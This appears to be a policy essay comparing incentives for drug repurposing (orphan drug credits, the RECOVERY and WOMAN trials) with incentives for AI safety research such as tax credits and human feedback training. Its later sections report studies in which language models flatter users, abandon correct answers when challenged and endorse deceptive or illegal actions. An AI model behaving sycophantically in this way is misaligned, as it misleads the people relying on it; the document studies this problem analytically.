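Some companies found ways to collect the credit for drugs with large markets. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify for orphan status, but fewer than 200,000 Americans have its most advanced stages, and Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained the status for a treatment aimed at those patients. Once the FDA approves such a drug, doctors can prescribe it off-label to anyone with Parkinson's. Yin used the case as an illustration and did not show that Titan had planned to reach this larger market.

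Dividing up a disease can help patients, since those with different forms may need different drugs. But Yin found that companies did it most often with diseases somewhat above the 200,000 limit, where they had the most to gain. When the six diseases lost their orphan status, trials for narrower versions of them almost quadrupled. Yin estimated that about 25 per cent of the trials the Act brought about were for artificially narrow diseases, including at least 10 per cent that companies would have run anyway under a broader label. The 10 per cent figure is very rough because it rests entirely on the six diseases.

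Regulators can make this harder. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* examined 814 American orphan approvals from 2011 to 2023 and found that European regulators had authorised 38 per cent of them without orphan status. One reason was that Europe has different rules for patient groups that companies define by a biological marker, such as a tumour mutation.

Companies have also brought back old products as orphan drugs. *The US Orphan Drug Act* (2010) identified at least 14 that had gone off the market. It also found that at least 9 per cent of orphan drugs had become blockbusters, which usually means sales of more than $1 billion a year. Some of these also treat common diseases, but a drug can earn a great deal from very few patients. Kalydeco treats a form of cystic fibrosis that affects 4 to 5 per cent of the roughly 30,000 Americans with the disease, and its maker, Vertex, reported $700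 million in revenue from it in 2016. Bagley and colleagues doubt that companies still need help to develop drugs they can sell at such prices, and suspect that much of the money now goes to drugs that would have reached the market anyway.

Defenders of the Act point to the patients it has helped. Fermaglich and Miller, who work in the FDA office that runs the programme, argue that rare diseases need much more drug development, since 95 per cent have no approved drug. Bagley and colleagues acknowledge that half of American orphan drugs are the first of their kind, a much higher share than among other drugs. Even *The US Orphan Drug Act*, which accuses some companies of abusing the law, would keep the incentives and make companies repay the subsidy on very profitable drugs. Subsidising a drug that becomes a blockbuster is not necessarily wasteful, because a company has to pay for trials before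 it knows how well the drug will sell. But the 95 per cent figure is a better argument for helping patients with rare diseases than for this particular credit, which has done least for the rarest diseases.

### Small markets and missing markets

A drug for a rare disease usually has few customers, but the company can keep competitors away, so a lower cost or a longer period of exclusivity may be enough to make the drug profitable. In a missing market, the company cannot keep competitors away, however many customers there are.

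The Act can create a missing market. If nobody can patent a substance and nobody sells it for any other purpose, the FDA's refusal to approve copies gives the company that develops it much the same protection as a patent. This is why Congress originally reserved the exclusivity for unpatented drugs.

The Orphan Drug Act does not work for drugs already sold as generics. Orphan exclusivity covers one drug for one disease, so, like a patent on a new use, it does not stop other companies from selling the drug for other diseases. If a company proved that metformin cured a rare cancer, pharmacists could still dispense the version labelled for diabetes, and the company would earn almost nothing from its trial.

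The tax credit would not help either. When R is zero, the company loses money at any credit rate below 100 per cent. A trial of metformin against a common cancer might qualify for the credit under the Act's original test, because no company could expect to recover the cost, but the company would still lose three-quarters of what it spent on the trial.

### A tax credit for AI safety research

A tax credit for AI safety would have the same strength and weakness. Suppose an AI developer is considering three safety techniques that would each cost $20 million to develop. The table shows how much the developer would gain or lose on each.

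| Technique | Worth to the developer | No credit | 25 per cent credit | 50 per cent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A content filter that it can sell | $30 million | Gains $10 million | Gains $15 million | Gains $20 million |
| A method that makes its chatbot slightly more reliable | $12 million | Loses $8 million | Loses $3 million | Gains $2 million |
| A published method for preventing a rare disaster | Nothing | Loses $20 million | Loses $15 million | Loses $10 million |

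With a 50 per cent credit, the government pays $10 million towards a filter that the developer would have built anyway. It pays another $10 million towards the reliability method, which the developer would otherwise have dropped. The credit also halves the cost of preventing the disaster, but the developer still has no reason to pay the other half.

A technique that nobody owns may still benefit the company that develops it. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, gives the example of Volvo, which let its competitors use the three-point seat belt in 1959 and went on to become one of the best-known car brands. If the disaster method improved its developer's reputation by an amount worth $12 million, a 50 per cent credit would be enough for the developer to fund it. But an AI company may gain less from its reputation than Volvo did, because drivers can see a seat belt and few of a chatbot's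 users would know how its maker had trained it.

A research credit also doesn't reward developers for adopting the methods they invent, since a developer could claim it, publish a method and then leave that method out of its own products. Arbel suggests a separate credit for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, which would give developers a reason to use the techniques as well as invent them.

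There are two detailed proposals for a research credit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a 25 per cent credit in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). To claim it, a company would have to spend more on safety than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety policy. The group wanted Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Eyal-Cohen and Arbel made the other proposal in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article. A draft of the article modelled its credit on the orphan drug credit, according to a review by the tax scholar Doron Narotzki.

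No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill based on either proposal. The AI tax credits in recent bills are for other things. For example, Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) includes a credit for worker training, and a list by the American Action Forum, a think tank, includes one for cybersecurity training.

The 2025 proposal also leaves important details unsettled. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a company that spends $40 million on safety research and receives a benefit of $10 million. But Haykel treats the $10 million as tax-exempt income, which at the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent would save the company only $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of what it spent. With a true credit on the whole safety budget, the government could pay far too much. At a rate of 25 per cent, a company that raised its spending from $40 million to $41 million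 would receive $10.25 million for doing $1 million of extra research. A credit on the increase alone would avoid this.

Haykel also notes that a developer operating at a loss could not use an ordinary tax credit, and suggests paying the credit in cash or letting the developer sell it.

### Relabelling product work as safety

The 2025 proposal covers eight broad areas, including data privacy, transparency and "human-AI collaboration", so much ordinary product development would qualify. Making a chatbot better at following instructions, for example, improves the product and could also count as alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. A company could meet the requirement to spend more than in the previous year by moving existing projects into its safety budget.

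Arbel takes this objection seriously but doubts it would be a large problem. AI companies already have strong reasons to invest in making their models more capable, so Arbel thinks it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially if exposure would damage their reputations. But a company doesn't need an elaborate scheme to relabel its work. It can do what it had already planned and describe it differently on its tax return, as some drug companies apparently did with their trials.

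It may also be harder to catch in AI. The FDA can at least check how many people have a disease. A tax inspector would have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety, and Narotzki warns that tax authorities may lack the expertise. Researchers have trouble with this question too. Arbel cites studies in which scores on many safety tests rose with the model's general ability.

Requiring companies to publish their findings could help. A company would often rather keep a commercially valuable method secret than give it to competitors in exchange for a quarter of its cost, so the work it published would more likely be on techniques it could not profit from owning. Publication would also spread those techniques, though it would leave the company with even less to gain from developing them.

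### Exclusive rights to a safety technique

Arbel accepts that tax credits do not fully solve the problem of copying, and suggests adding patents on safety methods. A patent's owner would have to license the method to anyone at a modest, fair price. Unlike an ordinary patent holder, the owner could not stop competitors from using the method, but would earn something from each one that did.

The fees would give a company a reason to develop some techniques that now earn nothing, but only if it could collect them. Orphan exclusivity is easy to enforce because no company can sell a new version of a drug without the FDA's approval. The United States has no similar approval system for AI models, so the owner of a safety patent would have to find the infringers itself. It could probably recognise a feature that users see, but a method that a competitor used only in training would be much harder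 to detect.

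## Publicly funded drug trials

A tax credit refunds only part of a trial's cost, so it doesn't help a company that would earn nothing from the result. A government or charity can instead pay for the whole trial. Publicly funded trials have settled some questions about old drugs within months, but other questions have gone decades without an answer.

### How RECOVERY tested several drugs at once

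The best-known recent example is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. Its two main funders were UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, and the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which pays for research in the National Health Service (NHS). They called for proposals in early February 2020 and provided £2.1 million, according to UKRI's *Two years on*. The trial's leaders, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University, finished a draft protocol on 10 March and enrolled their first patient nine days later, according to a case study in REF 2021, a national assessment of university research.

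At that point nobody had a proven treatment, and doctors were trying many drugs. Under the RECOVERY protocol, a doctor first ruled out any drug that the hospital didn't have or that might harm the patient. A website then randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the remaining drugs. The early candidates included dexamethasone, a steroid from the 1950s, and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug of about the same age.

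All the drugs shared one comparison group, which reduced the number of patients the trial needed. Suppose each of four drugs needs 2,000 patients and a comparison group of 4,000. Four separate trials would need 24,000 patients, but a single trial would need only 12,000. The organisers could also drop a drug that had failed or add a new one without setting up another trial. Researchers call this design a platform trial.

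The organisers could not work out in advance how many patients they needed, because nobody knew how many would die. A steering committee that had not seen the results later settled on at least 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care. If a fifth of the usual-care patients died, these numbers would give the trial at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that cut deaths by a fifth. The committee closed the dexamethasone comparison on 8 June. By then, the trial had randomised 11,303 patients in less than 12 weeks.

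### What the trial found

Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) published the final results for dexamethasone, comparing 2,104 patients assigned to receive it with 4,321 assigned to usual care alone. The table shows the share of patients who died within 28 days.

| Breathing support at the start | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3 per cent | 41.4 per cent |
| Oxygen only | 23.3 per cent | 26.2 per cent |
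| None | 17.8 per cent | 14.0 per cent |
| All patients | 22.9 per cent | 25.7 per cent |

Dexamethasone saved about one life for every eight patients on ventilators and one for every 35 on oxygen. It did not help patients who were breathing without support. More of them died on the drug than on usual care, although this difference could be due to chance. The drug cut deaths by a third only among patients on ventilators, although UKRI's *The RECOVERY trial* describes this as the reduction among hospital patients.

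Across all patients, the death rate was about 11 per cent lower with dexamethasone, or 17 per cent lower when adjusted for age. The dexamethasone group was by chance about a year older, and the researchers added the adjustment to their plan only after noticing this. That is a reason for some caution about the overall figure, but a year's difference in age could not explain the large benefit to patients on ventilators. Patients and doctors also knew who was receiving the drug, which could bias judgements about symptoms but is unlikely to bias a count of deaths.

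RECOVERY also found that several popular treatments did not work for hospital patients. Doctors had used hydroxychloroquine widely, without good evidence, after it received heavy media attention. The trial stopped assigning patients to it in June 2020. The antibiotic azithromycin, the HIV drug lopinavir, the gout drug colchicine and blood plasma from recovered patients did not help either. Two arthritis drugs, tocilizumab and baricitinib, reduced deaths.

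The organisers announced the dexamethasone result at lunchtime on 16 June, and Landray said in The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work* that "it became policy by tea time, and was saving lives by the weekend". UKRI estimates that by March 2021 the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide. Both figures are uncertain because nobody can observe who would have died without the drug. The worldwide figure is less certain because it also depends on how widely hospitals abroad used it.

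The trial was cheap for what it achieved. Pandemic PACT's *RECOVERY/Phase 2 Therapeutic Trials Reconfiguration*, an entry in a database of research grants, lists a second award of about $21.9 million for 2020 to 2023. The two awards total roughly $24.5 million, or about $500 for each of the 48,000 people who had joined by April 2023. If the British estimate of lives saved is right, the awards come to about $1,100 per life saved, not counting lives saved abroad. These figures leave out the cost of the hospital staff who enrolled patients and of the NIHR's national research network, which the government was already paying for.

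### Tranexamic acid took half a century

Tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot, was adopted much more slowly. Its inventors developed it in the early 1960s and hoped it would treat heavy bleeding after childbirth, according to Kennedy and Klemin (2026) in *Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund*. Doctors first used it for other purposes, such as dental surgery on people with haemophilia. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend it as a standard treatment for bleeding after childbirth until 2017. Such bleeding still kills nearly 45,000 women a year, almost all of them in poorer countries.

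Researchers had run several trials in the meantime, and most found that the drug reduced blood loss. But *Tranexamic acid for post-partum haemorrhage* describes these trials as poor in quality and too small to show whether the drug saved lives. The WOMAN trial, which changed the WHO's advice, began in 2009. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine ran it with money from the British government, charities and Pfizer. *The WOMAN trial*, a later study of the women who died, reports that it included 20,060 women in 193 hospitals across 21 countries. Recruitment ran from 2010 to 2016.

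WOMAN needed so many patients because few women with this kind of bleeding die of it in hospital. Among the women in the trial, 1.5 per cent of those on tranexamic acid and 1.9 per cent of those on a placebo bled to death, a difference of about one death for every 270 women treated. RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison had more than three times as many deaths from all causes as WOMAN, among a third as many patients. The emergency therefore explains only part of RECOVERY's speed, since its patients also died often enough to give a clear answer quickly.

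The evidence for tranexamic acid is also weaker than that for dexamethasone in ventilated patients. *Tranexamic acid for the prevention and treatment of bleeding in surgery, trauma* reports that the drug did not reduce deaths from all causes or the number of women who needed a hysterectomy. The reduction in deaths from bleeding was only just statistically significant. According to *Tranexamic Acid (TXA) for the Hemostatic Treatment of Post-Partum Hemorrhage (PPH)*, the reduction was larger among women treated within three hours of giving birth, of whom 1.2 per cent died of bleeding with the drug and 1.7 per cent without it. Results for part of a trial's patients can mislead, but the researchers had planned this comparison in advance because a trial in injured patients had suggested that early treatment mattered.

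Kennedy and Klemin estimate that a WHO recommendation five years earlier could have saved tens of thousands of lives. If early treatment prevents three in ten of these deaths, treating every woman in time would have saved nearly 70,000 lives. The real number would have been lower because many of the women who die never reach a well-equipped hospital, but the estimate holds even if only about a third of the women had received the drug.

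### Who tested generic drugs against COVID-19

The pandemic also showed which old drugs companies would test when the world suddenly needed a treatment. *Drug Repurposing During The COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Greenblatt, Gupta and Kao, examined 485 American trials that began in 2020 and 2021. They checked who sponsored each trial and whether the drugs already had generic competitors.

| Drugs in the trial | Number of trials | Industry was the only sponsor | Academic institutions were the only sponsors |
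|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs only | 274 | 59 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Existing drugs, all with generic competitors | 117 | 7 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Other existing drugs | 65 | 29 per cent | 35 per cent |

This fits the pattern in FDA approvals, where companies lose interest in a drug as generic competition approaches, but it doesn't prove that generics were the cause. Drugs with generic competitors tend to be older, and companies may have thought them less promising. The registered sponsor also doesn't always pay for the trial, since a university may run one on a government grant. But the disease was new, so companies could not have tested the best old drugs against it before their patents ran out.

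Universities and hospitals ran many trials of generic drugs but coordinated them badly. Hydroxychloroquine alone was in 44 of the American trials, about a fifth of those that tested an existing drug. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that testing so many drugs produces false hopes. If researchers tested 100 useless drugs once each, at the usual standard of statistical significance, they would expect two or three to look helpful by chance. Misleading early results for hydroxychloroquine led to side effects for patients and many more trials before doctors gave up on it.

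### Small budgets and slow recruitment

Even RECOVERY could have been faster with more money. It enrolled only about 15 per cent of eligible patients, and individual hospitals enrolled between 3 and 80 per cent. Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, modelled what might have happened if each of the 176 participating hospitals had assigned two more research nurses to the trial and enrolled half of its eligible patients. They concluded that the benefits would have outweighed the cost. But a year's pay for the 352 nurses would have been about £14 million, more than six times the trial's first grant.

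Gkekas and colleagues also cite an estimate that faster enrolment would have produced the dexamethasone result on 9 April instead of 16 June, saving at least 2,620 more lives. That date looks too early, because the trial measured deaths within 28 days and by 9 April even the first patient had been in it for only 21 days. Waiting the full 28 days would have moved the announcement to early May, still more than a month before 16 June.

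Trials outside an emergency often struggle too. Gkekas and colleagues cite a review of 388 trials that the NIHR funded between 1997 and 2020, in which a third needed extra time and a fifth lowered their recruitment targets. Public funders can also neglect a problem until it becomes urgent. Gale, Viney and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 response interim report*, record that the Medical Research Council, UKRI's medical funder, awarded £13 million for coronavirus research between the 2002 SARS outbreak and 2020. By mid-2021 it was leading COVID-19 projects worth £256 million.

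### Nobody to apply for approval or spread the news

After a successful trial, the FDA normally adds the new use to a drug's label only if someone, usually a company, applies for it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that academics and the bodies that fund them may lack the time or expertise to apply. By March 2022, American treatment guidelines for COVID-19 recommended eight existing drugs that had generic competitors. None of the eight had FDA approval or emergency authorisation for that use, compared with two of the six recommended drugs without generic competitors.

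This mattered little for dexamethasone, because hospitals already knew of the result and American doctors could prescribe the drug off-label. European regulators also issued a positive opinion on it after reviewing the RECOVERY data, a step that *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* treats as exceptional. For a less famous result, the lack of an approved use can be a serious obstacle, because drug companies employ sales staff to tell doctors about new uses but the law restricts advertising of unapproved ones.

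One example is metformin for prediabetes, in which blood sugar is high but not high enough for diabetes. The Diabetes Prevention Program, a large trial funded mostly by the US government, reported in 2002 that metformin cut new cases of diabetes by 31 per cent among people at high risk. More than twenty years later, the FDA had not approved it for this use. A company that applied for approval and promoted the new use would mostly increase its competitors' sales. Doctors may also have a medical reason not to prescribe it, since a programme of diet and exercise worked better than metformin in the same trial.

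The FDA can sometimes find an applicant itself. In September 2025 it announced that it would add a use to the label of leucovorin, an old generic that doctors give alongside some chemotherapy. The new use was for cerebral folate deficiency, in which too little of the vitamin folate reaches the brain. A generic drug's label generally has to match the original brand's, so the FDA asked GSK, which no longer sold the brand, to apply, and GSK agreed. This gave the FDA someone to file the application, but it didn't produce better evidence. The FDA relied on published case reports and research into how the drug works, with no large randomised trial. Officials also promoted leucovorin for autism based on a few small trials.

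In 2026 the FDA consulted patients and the healthcare industry about finding new uses for existing drugs. *Drug repurposing*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that respondents saw significant opportunities. They also wanted any new system to stay within the FDA's existing legal powers and avoid discouraging investment or competition. Within those limits, the FDA could make it easier to apply for approval of a new use but could do little to make a trial of a generic drug profitable.

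### A new fund for generic drugs

On 3 December 2026, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced a Generic Drug Repurposing Fund with $135 million in initial commitments. It reasons that no single company would gain enough from testing an old drug to pay for the trial. The fund will focus on diseases common in low- and middle-income countries, where companies have even less interest because patients cannot pay high prices.

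Kennedy, who will lead the fund, thinks AI will make it easier to find promising drugs in large sets of medical data, leaving clinical testing as the bottleneck. Much of the money will therefore go to late-stage trials that can change treatment guidelines. This is a sensible target because tranexamic acid and dexamethasone both reached patients through official guidance, without a company to promote them. The fund also plans to help patients get the drugs that trials show to work.

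Budish and colleagues estimate that there are 200 to 800 missing uses, but the fund could pay for only five or six trials on the scale of RECOVERY, and fewer if it also had to pay for the hospital staff and research network that RECOVERY got free. A platform trial can test many drugs, however. Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, credit RECOVERY with 13 results that changed medical practice by April 2023, which works out at less than $2 million each. Several of them, including Landray, had worked on the trial, so they are not neutral judges of its importance. Even if only half of those results mattered, the fund would get much more for its money by copying RECOVERY's design than by testing one drug at a time.

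### What made RECOVERY work

RECOVERY required very little work from busy hospitals. Its organisers borrowed this approach from a large heart attack trial of the 1980s. Buccheri and colleagues describe a three-page information leaflet for patients and a 20-minute training course for staff. Hospital staff filled in a one-page form when a patient joined and another when the patient died, went home or had been in the trial for 28 days. The researchers took most other information from more than 40 national datasets, using each patient's NHS number. This let them find out whether a patient had died after moving to another hospital.

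The trial also relied on earlier public investment. Gale and colleagues attribute its success mainly to the NIHR's existing nationwide research network and to a recruitment plan that researchers had prepared for a future pandemic. They work for the Medical Research Council, which helped pay for the trial, so they have a reason to praise past spending. But it is hard to see how anyone could have brought 170 hospitals into a trial in just under six weeks without such a network.

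The UK's chief medical officers encouraged doctors to take part in trials, writing that giving an unproven treatment outside a trial the patient could have joined wasted a chance to learn something that would help others, according to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*. Choosing which drugs to test took longer to organise. Gale and colleagues describe an early British programme, ACCORD, that the authorities suspended because trials were competing for hospitals and there was no clear way to decide which drug should go into which trial. An independent panel had taken over the choice by late summer 2020.

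The NHS also had a financial reason to act on the results. Gkekas and colleagues put the cost of dexamethasone at 23 pence a day, compared with about £1,750 a day for a patient on a ventilator. A drug company could not have recovered the cost of the trial from sales at that price, but a health service benefits from a cheap drug that works, whoever makes it. The NHS could also tell its own doctors to start using it.

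Other trials can copy the short forms and the shared comparison group, but they cannot reproduce the surge of patients in spring 2020. RECOVERY is still running, with four continuing comparisons, three for influenza and one for pneumonia (RECOVERY trial, 2026). The influenza comparison of dexamethasone had 571 patients by 11 May 2026, according to a letter from the trial's monitoring committee. The COVID-19 comparison enrolled more than ten times as many in its first 12 weeks.

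## Human feedback training, a safety technique that improved the product

No company could have recovered the cost of the RECOVERY trial from sales of dexamethasone, so public funders paid for it. AI companies, however, have spent their own money on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or human feedback training, a safety technique that anyone may copy. It improves an AI system using people's judgements of the system's behaviour. Researchers developed it as a step towards making AI systems do what people want, and it became a standard part of building commercial chatbots. It is the main counterexample to the worry that companies will neglect any safety technique they cannot own.

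### How the training works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, a formula scores the results, and the program gets better at whatever the formula measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that for many tasks nobody knows how to write the formula. A robot that scrambles eggs, for example, could score well on a rough formula without doing what its owner wanted. The paper connected this difficulty to a wider concern that AI systems would pursue goals that differ from human values.

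The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the formula with human choices. People watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A second program, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving every clip a score, r. It estimated the chance that a person would prefer clip 1 to clip 2 as

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

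If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent, and two points to 88 per cent. The robot then practised earning high scores from the reward model while people kept comparing new clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI later used the method on GPT-3, a language model that could continue a piece of text but often ignored instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors:

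1. The contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered more requests, and the researchers adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The contractors preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks based on a given text, such as summarising it, the new model made up information in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. OpenAI used the same kind of training for ChatGPT, which it launched later in 2022.

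Developers have since changed the method. Many now use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Some use another AI model to evaluate the answers against written rules, which reduces the need for human raters. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward the model for answers that pass an automatic check, such as a set of software tests.

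### Why companies paid

Ouyang and colleagues report that the last step of human feedback training took about 1.6 per cent as much computing as the original training of GPT-3 and helped users more than making the model a hundred times larger. The model at first became worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

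Companies still had a reason to invest in the method even though competitors could read about it. An improvement can win an AI developer customers even if its competitors later make the same improvement, because each developer sells its own model, whereas the makers of a generic drug all sell the same pill. A competitor also has to hire raters, collect comparisons and train its own model, since a company can keep its comparisons and trained model to itself even though the published idea is a public good.

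A more useful product was by far the strongest of the four reasons to pay for human feedback training. Companies had exclusive use of their data but not of the basic idea. Reputation probably helped, because a chatbot that insults people embarrasses its maker. Regulation hardly mattered, since no law required the training when ChatGPT came out.

Researchers disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, discussed this with critics in early 2023 in the comments on the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One critic thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought that imitating good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models already were. The critic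 later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which had behaved so erratically that the critic doubted it was a viable product. But it was a guess that Microsoft had built Sydney without human feedback training.

Another commenter suggested that human feedback does little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to launch a product. If so, ordinary quality tests would understate the training's commercial value.

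The history is better evidence that companies will adopt a useful safety technique than that they will invent one, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017 and nobody was selling chatbots like ChatGPT. However, Christiano doubts that the early work was essential, and expects other developers would have turned to human feedback once language models were good enough to make it worthwhile.

Commercial success may also have harmed safety, because a technique that makes AI more useful can attract investment and bring dangerous systems sooner. Christiano guessed that very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Neither had a precise way to measure this, but even the higher figure is small compared with the years researchers may need to solve harder safety problems.

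### What users like and what is safe

Human feedback training rewards answers that people prefer, which may not be accurate or safe. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Developers can use the same training to make a model refuse harmful requests, but the people making those requests usually won't consider a refusal an improvement.

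Flattery is a more common problem, because users may like it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief or approves of bad behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes it worse. In the simplest case, where all the agreeing answers have one score and all the correcting answers have another,

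new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap)

Here the gap is how much higher the reward model scores agreement than correction, and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 4). If agreement scores one point higher and β is 1, training raises the rate to about 40 per cent. Doubling β raises it to 65 per cent. If correction scores one point higher instead and β is 1, the rate falls to about 8 per cent.

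To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user stated or implied a wrong answer. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. They also had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, flattery increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. So preference training can reduce flattery as well as increase it, but the reward models scored flattery higher on a large minority of questions.

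Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for when in training sycophancy appears. They tested 13 versions of models from five families, some before and some after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then objected. When the user suggested a particular wrong answer, the assistants switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had first answered correctly. When the user only expressed doubt, the text predictors mostly kept their answers, and every assistant gave up correct answers more often than the text predictor it came from.

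Preference training did not always make the problem worse. In the Tülu 3 family, the models gave in most often after learning to imitate written answers, and less often after the preference training that followed. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew with every stage of training. Even before this training, models were influenced by a wrong answer if the user included it in the original question. Yao and colleagues mainly tested fairly small models, and only on multiple-choice questions, so the exact rates may not apply to the best commercial chatbots. But their results show that human feedback training does not reliably remove flattery, and that its effect depends heavily on how the training is done.

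A flattering chatbot can harm people who never use it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, including actions that involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The study's 2025 preprint reports that the flattery also made them trust the model more, and warns that this gives companies an incentive to keep it.

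Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that a developer could stop the training from increasing flattery by subtracting just enough from the score of answers that agree with the user. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. The developer would need a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief. The researchers did not test their exact correction on a model, but earlier research they cite found that a similar penalty reduced flattery. If users prefer to hear that they are right, though, a company that applies the penalty may lose some of them to a competitor. The technique would then have a commercial disadvantage that human feedback training itself mostly avoided.

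### Secrecy and too little sharing

A training method can earn money while it stays secret, unlike a new use for a drug. This gives an AI developer an extra reason to invest, but it also means that one company may have a useful safety method that other companies' users go without.

Suppose ten developers could each use a method that costs 20 to develop. The method is worth 30 to the first developer if it keeps the method secret, but only 18 if it publishes, because competitors' products improve too. The developer will therefore invest and keep the method secret. The other nine must then do without it or spend up to 180 in total to develop it themselves. If a government required publication, the developer would expect to lose 2 and would not start. A funder could instead offer the developer slightly more than 12 to publish once the method exists, which would be far cheaper than nine more research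 projects.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what causes a safety problem. Yao and colleagues could track flattery across the stages of training only in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released the models from each stage. For the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, they could compare only the starting model with the finished assistant. They could not have done even that for a commercial chatbot whose developer releases neither model.

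OpenAI published a detailed account of its human feedback training in 2022, so companies do not keep everything secret. But publication may not be enough for a method to spread quickly. In the debate with Christiano, the critic said that when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other leading developer with its own human feedback system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. If so, the technique spread more effectively through practical experience than through research papers. This makes secrecy more valuable to a company, because competitors may take a long time to use even published methods.

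### When business customers pay for safety

Many AI companies sell to other businesses, which may have more reason than individual users to want a chatbot that corrects mistakes. Tsoy models this kind of market, in which an AI provider and its competing client firms both pay for safety training.

An example shows what happens when the provider collects only part of what its safety work is worth. Suppose competition leads each of eight clients to want a safety level of 10. Each unit of training a client buys raises its own level by 1. The provider's training is more general, so 4 units raise every client's level by 2, and 16 units raise it by 4. A unit costs 1, whether the client or the provider pays for it.

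If the provider buys 4 units, each client has to add 8 of its own. If the provider bought 16 units, it would spend 12 more and save the clients 2 each, or 16 in all, so the industry would be 4 better off. But if the provider has half the bargaining power, it can recover only half of the clients' savings, or 8, through higher fees. That is less than the extra 12 it would spend, so it stops at 4 units.

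In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the clients make up the difference. A legal minimum of 16 units for the provider would save the industry 4 and leave every chatbot at a safety level of 10. The provider's profit would fall by 4 and the clients' combined profits would rise by 8. To make the chatbots safer, a regulator would have to set the provider's minimum much higher or regulate the finished chatbots. If the law required a level of 12 for the finished chatbots, each client would buy 2 more units and recover only part of the cost through fewer accidents. A stricter standard might lead clients to stop using AI.

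Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only shifts existing liability from the clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. Additional liability increases safety spending when training can prevent most of the accidents, but may otherwise reduce it by making the whole business less profitable.

All of this applies only to accidents that cost the client firms money. A travel agency has no similar reason to pay for research into whether the underlying AI model could help someone cause a pandemic, and Tsoy's model excludes such catastrophic risks.

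### For-profit safety companies

Some people in AI safety think companies that sell safety products should do more of the work. Such a company might monitor a bank's AI agents or block attempts to trick a customer service chatbot. Supporters argue that paying customers quickly reveal whether a product solves a real problem, while a nonprofit can spend years on research that nobody uses. Investors can also provide more money than charities, and nonprofits often depend on very few donors. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in 2022 before it collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

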